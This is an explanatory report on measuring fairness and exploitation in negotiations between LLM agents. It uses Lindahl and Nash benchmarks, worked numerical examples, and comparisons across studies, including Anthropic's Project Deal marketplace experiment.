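Kong and colleagues argue that agreement rates are a poor guide to what deals are worth. Their results support this only in part. Both measures rank the five agents in the same order, but they differ on the size of the gaps between agents. Moving from fixed rules to the prompted model raises the agreement rate by 40 percentage points and the index by about 10. Moving from there to TACTIC raises the agreement rate by only 10 points but the index by almost 12.

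The Economic Health Index does not measure exploitation, because it does not compare results with a fair share. TACTIC's higher score could come from better deals for everyone, from deals that favoured its own countries, or from both. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to know how each country would have done without a deal and choose a benchmark for dividing the gains. The benchmark would also have to cover all six countries, because a deal between two of them changes what the other four can get.

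## What changes when agents share the cost of a project, or when more than two negotiate?

In participatory budgeting, a group decides which shared projects to fund. Cities use it to let residents vote on how to spend public money, for example on street repairs or public safety. *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions* (Goyal, Sarmasarkar and Goel, 2023) describes the usual setup, in which each project has a fixed cost and the city has a limited budget. In Zhang and colleagues' third game, LLM agents face a similar decision.

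Envy-freeness means that nobody prefers another agent's items to their own, so it is little use as a test of fairness when agents share a single project, such as a park. Fain, Goel and Munagala therefore look for a different standard in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (2016). When people pay for a project themselves, they can value it differently and contribute different amounts, so the natural benchmark concerns their contributions.

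### Lindahl cost sharing

Under Lindahl cost sharing, each party pays for a shared good in proportion to how much it values that good. Suppose Alice and Bob can build a shared workshop for $60. The workshop is worth $60 to Alice and $40 to Bob, so Alice pays 60% of the cost, or $36, and Bob pays $24. This leaves Alice with a surplus of $24 and Bob with $16.

If Alice pays $20 and Bob pays $40, Alice's surplus is $40 and Bob's is zero, so Alice is $16 above her fair share and Bob is $16 below his. If they fail to agree, the workshop doesn't go ahead. Alice is then $24 below her fair share and Bob is $16 below his, but neither has exploited the other.

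The rule comes from the economist Erik Lindahl. As Chen and Zeckhauser explain in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, each participant reports how much of the good they would want at any given share of the cost. The rule sets the shares so that everyone wants the same amount. Suppose the workshop could be any size and Alice valued each extra square metre 1.5 times as much as Bob did. They would want the same size only if Alice paid 1.5 times as much per square metre, which is a 60–40 split.

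This argument is weaker when the project's size is fixed. Alice would want the workshop at any price up to $60 and Bob at any price up to $40, so every split in which Alice pays between $20 and $60 meets Lindahl's condition. Paying in proportion to value is an extra rule that picks one of these splits.

Lindahl's outcome also has some support as a prediction of what the parties will agree to. *Bargaining over Public Goods*, by Dávila, Eeckhout and Martinelli, proposes a procedure in which the parties bargain separately over personal prices and the amount of the good. As the cost of bargaining falls, the equilibria approach Lindahl's outcome.

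The benchmark uses the parties' true values, which they have reason to hide. If Alice claimed that the workshop was worth only $30 to her, the proportional rule would charge her about $26. If she claimed $20, she would pay $20 and Bob would get no surplus. If she claimed less than that, the two claimed values would add up to less than the cost, and the workshop would not seem worth building. An experimenter who assigned the values can detect this understatement, but Bob can't.

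### Why equal scores can mean different things

If both parties get zero without a deal, the Nash solution divides the $40 joint surplus equally. Alice then pays $40 and Bob pays $20, each $4 away from their Lindahl payment. The table shows how far each party's surplus is from its fair share under the two benchmarks.

| Alice pays, Bob pays | Surpluses (Alice, Bob) | Difference from Lindahl share | Difference from Nash share |
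|---|---|---|---|
| $36, $24 | $24, $16 | $0, $0 | +$4, −$4 |
| $38, $22 | $22, $18 | −$2, +$2 | +$2, −$2 |
| $40, $20 | $20, $20 | −$4, +$4 | $0, $0 |
| $20, $40 | $40, $0 | +$16, −$16 | +$20, −$20 |
| No workshop | $0, $0 | −$24, −$16 | −$20, −$20 |

When Alice pays $38, the Lindahl and Nash benchmarks give different answers about who took too much. Lindahl gives both parties the same return, 40 cents for every dollar of value they get from the workshop. Nash gives them the same gain in dollars, which makes sense if what matters is either party's power to block the project.

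This is a problem for an index that changes benchmark between games, as Zhang and colleagues' does. If a buyer and a seller split a $40 surplus equally, both score zero under Nash. If Alice and Bob split the $40 surplus from the workshop equally, Bob gets 25% more than his fair share under Lindahl and Alice gets 17% less than hers. Equal scores in two games therefore need not mean equal unfairness, and a difference in scores could come partly from the change of benchmark. Comparing scores within one game is safer, for example to see whether they rise with the capability gap. An experimenter could also score the shared projects under both benchmarks.

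The benchmarks can agree when a group spends a fixed public budget that nobody can keep. Suppose ten residents have $100 to spend. Nine care only about a park and one cares only about a library, and each resident's payoff is proportional to the spending on the project they care about. Maximising the product of their payoffs gives $90 to the park and $10 to the library. Lindahl's method gives the same result if each resident controls a tenth of the budget. Fain and colleagues prove that the two methods agree for a broad class of payoffs, including all those proportional to spending. The benchmarks differ for Alice and Bob because each of them keeps whatever they don't contribute.

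### When one party would pay anyway

Suppose the workshop is worth $90 to Alice instead of $60. If the talks fail, she will build it alone and gain $30, and Bob will gain $40 by using it for free. Bob would pay about $18 under the Lindahl solution and gain only $22, so he would do better to refuse. He would pay nothing under the Nash solution with these no-deal payoffs.

Chen and Zeckhauser work through a similar case in which two countries, one four times as large as the other, contribute to a public good such as reducing emissions. Payoffs can be negative here, but only the differences between them matter.

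| Outcome | Large country contributes | Small country contributes | Large country's payoff | Small country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.372 | 0.086 | −0.375 | 0.347 |
| Lindahl | 1.414 | 0.354 | 0.279 | 0.070 |
| Nash, starting from no agreement | 1.623 | 0.209 | −0.213 | 0.431 |

The small country would be worse off under Lindahl than with no agreement, because the large country contributes a lot in either case. Chen and Zeckhauser therefore think a workable agreement must start from what each country would do alone. The economist Mancur Olson called the tendency of large members to contribute disproportionately the "exploitation of the great by the small". Chen and Zeckhauser found signs of it in the pledges before the 2015 Paris climate conference, when countries with larger national incomes tended to promise larger cuts relative to income.

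In a game like this, an agent could score far above its Lindahl share because it cares less about the project, even if it is no better at negotiating.

### Failing to choose the same project

Zhang and colleagues found weaker signs of exploitation in participatory budgeting than in the other two games. The thesis abstract describes the game as "more coordination-limited under scarcity", meaning that when money is short, the main difficulty is agreeing on what to fund.

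When money is scarce, agents who each fund their own favourite project can both end up with nothing. Suppose a library and a park cost $60 each, and Alice prefers the library and Bob the park. If they have $60 each, both can pay for their own favourite. If they have $40 each, they can afford only one project between them, and neither goes ahead if each puts their $40 towards their own favourite. An index based on partner shortfall would still give both a positive score, so it is especially important in this game to use an index based on an agent's own gain.

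Agents can also waste money on projects that do go ahead. In an example from Fain and colleagues, each side has a favourite project that only it values, and everyone values a third project somewhat. Suppose there are two equal sides, payoffs are proportional to spending, and full funding makes a favourite worth 60 points to its side and the third project worth 40 to each side. Both sides get 30 points if each spends its half of the budget on its favourite, but 40 if they pool the money for the third project.

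Projects may also overlap. Goyal and colleagues point out that some residents might see new streetlights and extra police officers as two solutions to the same problem. If either is worth 40 to a resident and both together are worth 45, funding the second adds only 5. A Lindahl calculation that treats the projects separately would charge this resident as if the two were worth 80.

Good advice could prevent some of these failures. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) studies groups in which each person controls an equal part of the budget. Someone who wants two projects to get half the money each may regret splitting their own part if most others give everything to the first project. The paper computes a recommendation for each person, and nobody can do better by ignoring theirs if everyone else follows. Negotiating agents have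 to find such a plan without these recommendations.

Coordination problems might also explain why Zhang and colleagues found in the workshop paper that treaty bargaining stayed more stable than participatory budgeting when agents differed in capability. If a weaker agent backs a project that the group can't afford, its stronger partner loses too. A capability gap could then change the results considerably without much exploitation.

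### Fair shares in larger groups

Both benchmarks extend to more than two agents. The Nash solution maximises the product of everyone's surpluses, and Lindahl still divides the cost in proportion to value. Suppose the workshop is worth $60 to Alice and $40 to Bob, as it was originally, and Carol joins them, valuing it at $20.

| | Value | Lindahl payment | Lindahl surplus | Nash payment | Nash surplus |
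|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $60 | $30 | $30 | $40 | $20 |
| Bob | $40 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Carol | $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 | $20 |

Carol uses the workshop for free under the Nash solution, because any payment would leave her with less than the others. The benchmarks now differ by $10 for Alice, up from $4 with two agents.

Lindahl's method may also allow several fair outcomes. In an example from *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2025), three members of an organisation choose between two office sites, or a lottery over them. The right-hand site gives them payoffs of (1, 0, 0.5) and the left-hand site gives (0, 1, 1). Each member gets the same amount of play money and faces personal prices for the two sites. In equilibrium, all three choose the same lottery, and no other lottery would raise more money at those prices.

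The Nash solution, which picks the left-hand site with a probability of about 58%, is one such equilibrium, and so is every lottery with a probability between that and 67%. The first member's fair payoff can therefore be anything from 0.33 to 0.42. A payoff of 0.38 is about 10% below the top of this range and 14% above the bottom, so the experimenter has to choose one outcome or report a range of scores.

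### Coalitions and focal points

With three agents, two can agree at the expense of the third. Suppose three agents divide $90 and any two of them can decide the split. Two might take $45 each and leave the third with nothing. The excluded agent could then offer one of them $50 and keep $40. That deal is no more secure, because in any division the two agents who get least have at most $60 between them and could do better by splitting the whole $90.

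An agent's earnings therefore depend heavily on how often it is in the winning pair. If the pairs form at random and split the money equally, each agent wins two thirds of the time and averages its fair share of $30. An agent that is always in the winning pair averages $45, which is 50% more than its fair share, even though it never takes more than its ally. The other two average $22.50 if they take turns as the ally. Comparing payoffs only within the winning pair would miss this advantage.

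Fain and colleagues use the core to protect minorities in participatory budgeting. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by spending its proportional share of the budget. In the example with ten residents, spending the whole $100 on the park fails this test, because the library's one supporter could do better by spending a $10 share on the library. An even split also fails, because the park's nine supporters could spend $90 on the park. Giving the park $90 and the library $10 passes.

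A core outcome always exists in Fain and colleagues' model, which allows partial funding. It is harder to guarantee when each project must be funded completely or not at all. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (2026) proves that a core outcome exists for elections of this kind with up to eight voters, so the result would not cover a group of ten.

In preliminary experiments with more than two agents, Zhang and colleagues found that capability advantages could persist and sometimes grow through coalitions and focal points, even though a larger group gives weaker agents the chance to unite against a stronger one. A focal point is an option that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it. Chen and Zeckhauser give equal contributions as a natural focal point for parties in similar positions. When the parties differ, there may be no obvious choice, and an agent that makes a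 clear proposal early could get the others to settle on it.

The workshop paper includes groups of up to ten agents, which could provide a further test of this, but its abstract does not report the effect of group size separately.

An index based on contributions could miss an advantage of this kind. Suppose Alice and Bob can afford only one of two projects, each costing $60. A workshop is worth $60 to Alice and $40 to Bob, and a garden is worth $40 to Alice and $60 to Bob. If Alice always persuades Bob to choose the workshop and they make the Lindahl payments, she gains $24 and he gains $16, yet both score zero on the index every time. If they tossed a coin between the projects, each would gain $20 on average, so Alice gets 20% more than her fair share by that benchmark. To detect this, an experimenter would have to record whose favourite projects the group funds as well as who pays for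 them.

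## Do more capable models take more than a fair share from weaker ones?

More capable agents enlarge the joint surplus, but they also take more from weaker partners. Zhang and colleagues found both effects when they varied the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and the degree of competition between them. They measured capability by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between two models' answers, and by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, that a model could use to reason before it replied.

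The method resembles research on scaling laws, which plots a model's performance against its size or training computation and looks for a regular trend. Here, play shifted from fair to exploitative as ratings rose within the range of models available at the time, but the abstract does not give the rating at which this happened. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off.

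### How the weaker side can lose when the deal grows

Under the Nash solution, Alice's fair share of the bicycle, lamp and clock is worth 8 to her, and Bob's is worth 5 to him. The table shows four ways their payoffs could change if Alice switches to a more capable agent while Bob keeps his old one.

| Before (Alice, Bob) | After (Alice, Bob) | Change in joint surplus | Change for Bob | Bob's final payoff against his fair share |
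|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | (8, 5) | +6 | 0 | 0% |
| (2, 5) | (9, 3) | +5 | −2 | −40% |
| (1, 7) | (8, 5) | +5 | −2 | 0% |
| (9, 2) | (9, 3) | +1 | +1 | −40% |

The joint surplus grows every time. When the payoffs go from (2, 5) to (9, 3), Alice's new agent no longer gives up the bicycle and also gets her the clock, so Bob loses 2 points and ends up well below his fair share. Lewis and colleagues' imitator also scored less against the improved agent, even though the joint payoff rose.

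But Bob can lose points without being exploited. If he starts with 7, he is 40% above his fair share, and he loses 2 points by moving to (8, 5), which is a fair deal. If he starts with 2, the new agent can raise his payoff to 3 and still leave him 40% below his fair share. That is a Pareto improvement, but Alice still has more than her fair share.

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose two agents used to split $100 equally, and replacing one with a more capable agent raises the joint surplus to $125. The weaker side now needs 40% to keep its $50, and 50% to get its fair share of $62.50. If it gets between 40% and 50%, it is better off than before but gets less than its fair share.

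### Why exploitation might start at a certain level of capability

The crossover may occur because agents run out of ways to improve a deal. Two weak agents can both fall short of their fair shares, as North and South did when they met halfway on the bridge's site and toll. A more capable agent can then gain by finding better trades, without hurting its partner. Near the Pareto frontier few such trades remain, and any further gain has to come at the partner's expense. Exploitation scores would therefore start below zero and rise above it as deals became efficient, even if every model were only trying to earn as much as it could.

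The crossover also depends on the benchmark. Suppose a model rated 1,300 averages 5% below its fair share, and its successors gain 1 percentage point for every 20 points of rating. They reach their fair share at 1,400. If another benchmark sets the same party's fair share 5% lower, the crossover moves down to 1,300. An exact threshold would therefore mean little unless the benchmark were known. It would also describe an average, not a sudden start to exploitation.

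A trend line is also less informative under high competition, where Zhang and colleagues found that payoffs no longer rose consistently with capability. For example, if models rated 1,300, 1,400 and 1,500 earned average payoffs of 4, 6 and 5, a straight line fitted to these results would show a small, steady benefit from capability, even though the middle model did best.

### Why more reasoning does not reliably help

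Larger reasoning budgets did not reliably improve results in Zhang and colleagues' games. Sarker and colleagues' agents accepted far fewer harmful deals once they could reason, but allowing a model to reason is different from giving a reasoning model more tokens. An agent that can already add up its payoffs correctly has fewer mistakes left to fix, and no amount of reasoning reveals its partner's private values with certainty.

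Reasoning might also make agents less cooperative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites a 2025 finding by Li and Shirado that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Less cooperation could shrink the joint surplus in a cost-sharing game. However, in the foundation's own experiments, recent models consistently acted selfishly in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning enabled, so reasoning can't fully explain the selfishness.

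In practice, someone whose agent faces a stronger model can't count on making up the difference by paying for more tokens.

### Capability and provider

Liang and Xu separated the size of the surplus from its division and found that capability mainly affects the size. They sorted their nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba into three tiers, from each company's flagship to a baseline model of the previous generation. Their full experiment has 9,840 negotiations, and the table covers the 2,160 in which a model negotiated with a copy of itself.

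| Tier | Share of the maximum joint surplus | Average rounds to agree | Contracts that lost money for one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The flagship models took longer because they made and rejected more proposals instead of settling for an early rough offer. They also had almost no surplus left to find, so a flagship model could gain much more only by taking it from its partner.

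Models in the same tier can differ considerably. Among the baseline models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash achieved 98.7% of the maximum surplus, as much as Alibaba's flagship, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini achieved 84.6%. GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's baseline model are the only two of the nine models that don't reason before answering. The loss-making contracts may therefore result more from a lack of reasoning than from low capability in general.

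The split of the surplus varied more by provider than by model tier. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A capability gap can't explain these differences, because both sides were the same model.

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the less capable GPT-5-mini. The next table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus. The figure of about 52% follows from their finding that swapping the two models' roles shifts the split by roughly 17 percentage points.

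| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | about 52% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The more capable model gets more in either role, but sellers also have an advantage that is easy to mistake for an effect of capability. A GPT-5.2 seller takes 65% of the surplus from GPT-5-mini, or 30% more than an equal share. It still takes 62% when it sells to a copy of itself, or 24% more than an equal share, so most of the excess doesn't depend on having a weaker partner.

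Averaging over both roles gives a better estimate. On average, GPT-5.2 gets about 58% of the surplus when it negotiates with GPT-5-mini. That is 17% more than an equal share, which is the Nash share if we ignore the cost of delay.

Differences between providers can be just as large. When the three flagship models negotiated with one another, Gemini-3-Pro got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Its average of 57.5% gave it about the same advantage over rival flagships as GPT-5.2 had over a weaker model. Qwen3-Max got only 27% as a seller, even though it was nearly as good as the other flagships at creating surplus when it negotiated with itself.

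A model's provider does not explain why it bargains as it does. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, without written messages, GPT-5-mini buyers' share of the surplus rose from 42% to 51%, so some of the pattern came from what the agents wrote to each other. The three providers still ranked in the same order.

These results are compatible with the trend Zhang and colleagues found. In a sample of more than 30 models, differences between providers may partly cancel out and leave an average effect of capability, but that average is a weak predictor of how two particular models will divide a deal. The trend could also be misleading if the highest-rated models came mostly from providers whose models happen to bargain hard. Checking for the same trend among models from a single provider would help rule this out.

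The GPT-5.2 pairing is a small test of this kind. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) also uses models from only one provider. Claude agents traded books on behalf of Anthropic's employees, and researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. Liang and Xu, by contrast, found that instructions about patience mattered most, but they gave their agents explicit numbers that changed the value of every later offer.

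### Models that outperform most others

*The Illusion of Rationality*, by Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, reports that some models dominate others. In its main comparison, six models haggled over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores very close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

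Ríos and colleagues compare the two sides' payoffs but do not calculate fair shares. This makes little difference for a completed sale, because the Nash price of 50 gives each side 10, so whoever earns more than the other has also exceeded its fair share. It matters more when negotiations fail. If an agent averages 12 to its partner's 8 in completed sales but a quarter of its negotiations fail, their overall averages are 9 and 6. The agent still earns more than its partner, but both earn less than their fair shares.

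The experiment also includes a resource exchange game, in which an agent's payoff is the change in the number of items it holds. Every item one agent gains comes from the other, so the joint payoff is always zero. The game can show which model comes out ahead, but not whether a capable model increases the joint payoff.

Whether the buyer or the seller does better in a sale also depends on the gap between their limits. When Claude negotiated with itself, sellers did better until the gap reached about 50. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65. The main comparison used a gap of 20, at which sellers did better with both models. A model that seems to exploit buyers in these games might therefore be generous to them when the gap is much larger.

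*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests 13 LLM agents against a simulated partner whose private limit and strategy the experimenters control, so differences in results are easier to trace to the agent than in these contests. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal but differed in how much of the surplus they took. This fits Liang and Xu's finding that models can be equally good at creating value and still divide it very differently.

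In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared people with four LLMs and found that better models did not negotiate better. They studied how quickly and how rigidly each side made concessions, with and without written messages.

In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters in five standard games. They found a weak correlation of 0.37 between a model's size and its payoff, so size accounted for about 14% of the variation in payoff.

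The smallest models scored highest in some of the games. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. Granite4.1 3B always did this and had the top score, 74.3 out of 100. The much larger Llama3.3 70B scored 73.8, a difference within the margin of error. Granite4.1 3B also had the top score in Chicken, where each player can dare or give way and both do badly if both dare. It never dared, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version dared in 96% of rounds and scored 18 points lower.

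Larger models generally did better in Cournot Duopoly, where two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Llama3.3 70B scored highest, at 48.9, compared with 26.0 for Granite4.1 3B. The Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models held back their output, so the larger models' scores may have come partly from taking advantage of cooperative opponents. But the 30-billion-parameter Granite model scored only 13.2, so size wasn't decisive even in this game.

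This is limited evidence about exploitation because the players choose actions without negotiating a deal, and parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's capability. The study is more useful for showing how noisy these comparisons are. Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 repetitions per pairing before the number of detectable differences between models levelled off. Ríos and colleagues had 20 games for each pair of models in each role. If Zhang and colleagues had divided 5,000 games equally among all 435 possible pairs of 30 models, each pair would have had about 11. That can be enough to estimate a trend across all the models, but not to tell which of two similar models takes more from the other.

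Yale University announced a larger comparison in December 2026, with 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations* (2026) reports that the university called the results some of the clearest yet on which model wins and why. The announcement does not name the models or the winner, so it does not yet add evidence on capability or fairness.

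### How the studies measure capability and fairness

Among these studies, only Zhang and colleagues' compares payoffs with a fair share. The others use different standards, and they also measure capability differently.

| Study | How it compares models | Standard for their payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LMArena Elo and reasoning tokens | Fair share under Nash or Lindahl |
| Liang and Xu | Tier and provider | Prediction of an equilibrium |
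| Ríos and colleagues | Individual models | The other party's payoff |
| *TERMS-Bench* | Individual models | Best result for an agent that knows the partner's hidden limit and strategy |
| Mammadli and colleagues | Number of parameters | Lowest and highest payoffs in the game |

As with Liang and Xu's impatient buyers, whether an agent seems to have done well or badly can depend on the standard used. If a buyer gets $70 of a $100 surplus when a well-informed buyer could have got $90, *TERMS-Bench* would count this as taking too little, while an exploitation index would count it as taking $20 more than a fair share.

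LMArena Elo has its own difficulties. Visitors to the LMArena website ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings convert these votes into a single scale, on which

probability that voters prefer model A = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

With a lead of 100 points, voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time, and with a lead of 200 points, about 76%. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it doesn't convert into dollars or shares of a surplus. The votes also don't test bargaining. A model can earn a high rating because it writes clearly, knows a lot or has a pleasant manner, and a pleasant manner might even make it concede more.

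If the rating is a noisy measure of bargaining skill, the skill's real effect is probably larger than the measured one. For example, if half the variation in ratings is noise unrelated to bargaining, the measured effect will be about half the true one. But other influences could inflate the measured effect. Newer models tend to have higher ratings, and companies may also have trained them more to act as agents. The trend would then partly reflect this training instead of the general ability that voters reward.

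A single rating also can't show that a model such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet is good in one role, buyer or seller, and poor in the other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar results on general benchmarks, which did not predict how differently they would bargain. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues found that scaffolding, meaning extra structure that guides how a model plans and acts, helped weaker models the most. Scaffolding could therefore narrow the gap between two negotiators without changing their LMArena ratings.

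Rating models by their negotiations would be more direct, but counting wins is a poor way to do it. Suppose Bob values the bicycle, lamp and clock at 1, 5 and 4, while Alice still values them at 8, 1 and 1. The fair deal gives her 8 and Bob 9, which counts as a loss for Alice. If she takes the lamp as well as the bicycle, she wins by 9 to 4, and her rating rises for making a less efficient and less fair deal. Zhu and colleagues instead rank models by the payoffs they earn.

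Ranking models by their negotiation payoffs makes the question circular, because the more capable models are then by definition the ones that earn more. LMArena Elo avoids this problem because it is measured outside the game. Another option is to measure bargaining skill in one game, such as haggling over a price, and exploitation in a different one, such as negotiating a treaty. If results from the first game predicted exploitation scores better than Elo did, that would be good evidence that bargaining skill matters more than general capability.

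## Can exploitation be measured in real trades, where true values are hidden?

To measure exploitation in a sale, a researcher needs to know the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest price the buyer would pay. In a simulated negotiation, the researcher sets both prices. When people sell their own belongings, the researcher has to ask the buyer and seller for these prices, and their answers may be wrong.

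### How a wrong limit changes the score

Suppose a desk sells for $63. The seller would have accepted as little as $40 and the buyer would have paid up to $80, so the Nash price is the midpoint, $60, and the seller got $3 more than a fair share. The table shows how the scores change if either person gives the researcher a limit that is $10 off.

| Limits the researcher uses | Midpoint | Seller's score | Buyer's score |
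|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $80 (the true limits) | $60 | +$3 | −$3 |
| $50 and $80 (the seller overstates) | $65 | −$2 | +$2 |
| $40 and $70 (the buyer understates) | $55 | +$8 | −$8 |
| $50 and $70 (both) | $60 | +$3 | −$3 |

An error in one limit moves the midpoint by half as much. The seller's true score is $3, so overstating the seller's minimum by more than $6 makes the seller appear to have lost out. If the researcher overstates the seller's minimum by $10 and understates the buyer's maximum by $10, the errors cancel in this score but not in a ratio. The seller's surplus is 15% above the fair share, but it appears to be 30% above because the researcher thinks there was only $20 to divide instead of $40.

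Averaging over many sales removes random errors, at least from a score in dollars, but it doesn't help if most sellers overstate their minimums.

### Why people might give the wrong limit

Many people have never thought about the least they would take for an old desk. Others may tell their agent a minimum higher than their real one, for fear that it will otherwise give in too easily. People have another reason to misstate their limits if the score affects them, such as when a marketplace uses it to settle complaints.

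In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) asks whether a market can allocate scarce goods efficiently and fairly without participants revealing everything they know and want. Aldridge surveys trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and concludes that new technology has changed the cost of the known impossibility results but has not removed them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a famous result of this kind. If a buyer and a seller each know only their own limit and can't be sure that a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary trading rule can guarantee that every worthwhile sale goes ahead unless an outsider subsidises the trade.

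A researcher who only wants to measure values has an easier task. In one standard method, the seller states a minimum and the experimenter then draws a price at random. The seller must sell at that price if it is at least the minimum, and otherwise keeps the item. Overstating the minimum can't raise the price, and it might prevent a sale the seller would have wanted. However, the item may be sold before the agents can negotiate over it. An experimenter could ask for minimums for every item, then apply the method to a few picked at random and let the agents negotiate over the rest.

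For mass-produced goods, market prices can partly replace people's answers. Zhu and colleagues collected the retail prices of 100 real products, estimated their wholesale costs, and gave both figures to the seller agents. Suppose a pair of headphones costs the seller $60 wholesale and sells for $100 in shops, which puts the midpoint at $80. A sale at $76 then looks slightly generous to the buyer. But if this buyer would pay at most $85, the midpoint is $72.50 and the seller got more than a fair share. Some goods, such as handmade paintings, have no retail price.

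### Trading real belongings in Project Deal

Anthropic ran Project Deal in its San Francisco office in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. Claude first interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each person had a $100 budget. Anthropic later added their sales, subtracted their purchases, and paid them the balance as a gift card. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack, a workplace messaging app, without consulting anyone.

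Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and belongings. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which one only after completing a survey. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then met to exchange the goods.

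The interviews provided some of the information a fairness benchmark needs. Sellers stated their minimum prices, and Anthropic used these to calculate how much of the gap between the asking price and the minimum an agent captured. If a seller asks $40, would accept $20 and gets $30, the agent has captured half the gap. The seller's share of the surplus, however, also depends on the most the buyer would have paid. The seller's $10 gain is a quarter of the surplus if the buyer would have paid $60, but five sixths if the buyer would have paid only $32.

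Buyers' limits are harder to establish, because the interviews took place before anyone could see what was for sale. Rowan, an employee, wanted a bike, and Rowan's agent announced that it could spend up to $100, its whole budget, on one of any kind. That figure may be a poor guide to what a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair was worth to Rowan. Another agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. It matched the user's tastes well, but a second identical snowboard is presumably worth much less than the first.

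Stated prices can also reflect how someone wants to bargain. Sellers who asked for aggressive agents gave asking prices about $26 higher on average than other sellers. Their items sold for about $6 more, and Anthropic attributes almost all of that difference to the higher asking prices. If these sellers also overstated their minimums, a benchmark based on the interviews would understate their gains.

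### What a price gap can show

Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the median price of $12. If the two models had been equally good, differences at least this large would have arisen by chance about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. Opus's advantage fits the results of simulated negotiations between stronger and weaker models.

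Comparing identical items is important because average prices also depend on what is being sold. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. Anthropic estimates that changing the buyer's model changes the price by $2.45, less than half of this $5.55 gap, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the items sold.

A price gap for one item reveals how far apart two exploitation scores are, but not where either one lies. If s is the seller's minimum and b is the buyer's maximum, then

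seller's score = price − (s + b) / 2

When the same two people trade the same item in two markets, s and b stay the same, so they cancel when we subtract one score from the other. That leaves exactly the difference in price. For example, Opus sold one seller's folding bike to Rowan for $65, and Haiku sold the same seller's bike to Rowan for $38. The next table shows scores for both sales under three invented pairs of limits.

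| Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Midpoint | Haiku's score at $38 | Opus's score at $65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $66 | $38 | $0 | +$27 |
| $25 | $78 | $51.50 | −$13.50 | +$13.50 |
| $30 | $100 | $65 | −$27 | $0 |

Opus scores $27 more than Haiku with every pair of limits. With the first pair, Opus took far more than a fair share from Rowan. With the last, Opus got exactly a fair price, and Haiku got a worse one for its user. The average advantage of $2.68 could likewise come from Opus taking more than a fair share or from Haiku getting less than one.

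The two sales narrow the possibilities. If neither agent made a deal its user would have refused, the seller's minimum was at most $38 and Rowan's maximum was at least $65. If we also assume that the seller's minimum was at least $0 and Rowan's maximum was at most $100, the midpoint is between $32.50 and $69. Haiku's price was then between $31 too low and $5.50 too high, and Opus's was between $4 too low and $32.50 too high. But agents don't always respect their users' limits. Zhu and colleagues found that seller agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost.

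Limits can also change from one market to another. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and several agents bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. Suppose the seller would have accepted $20 and the final buyer would have paid $80, making the midpoint $50. At $65, Opus seems to have taken $15 too much. But if another buyer had already offered $60, and we treat that offer as the seller's disagreement point, the fair price rises to $70 and Opus got $5 too little. To score such a sale, a researcher would need a record of the rival offers as well as the two people's limits.

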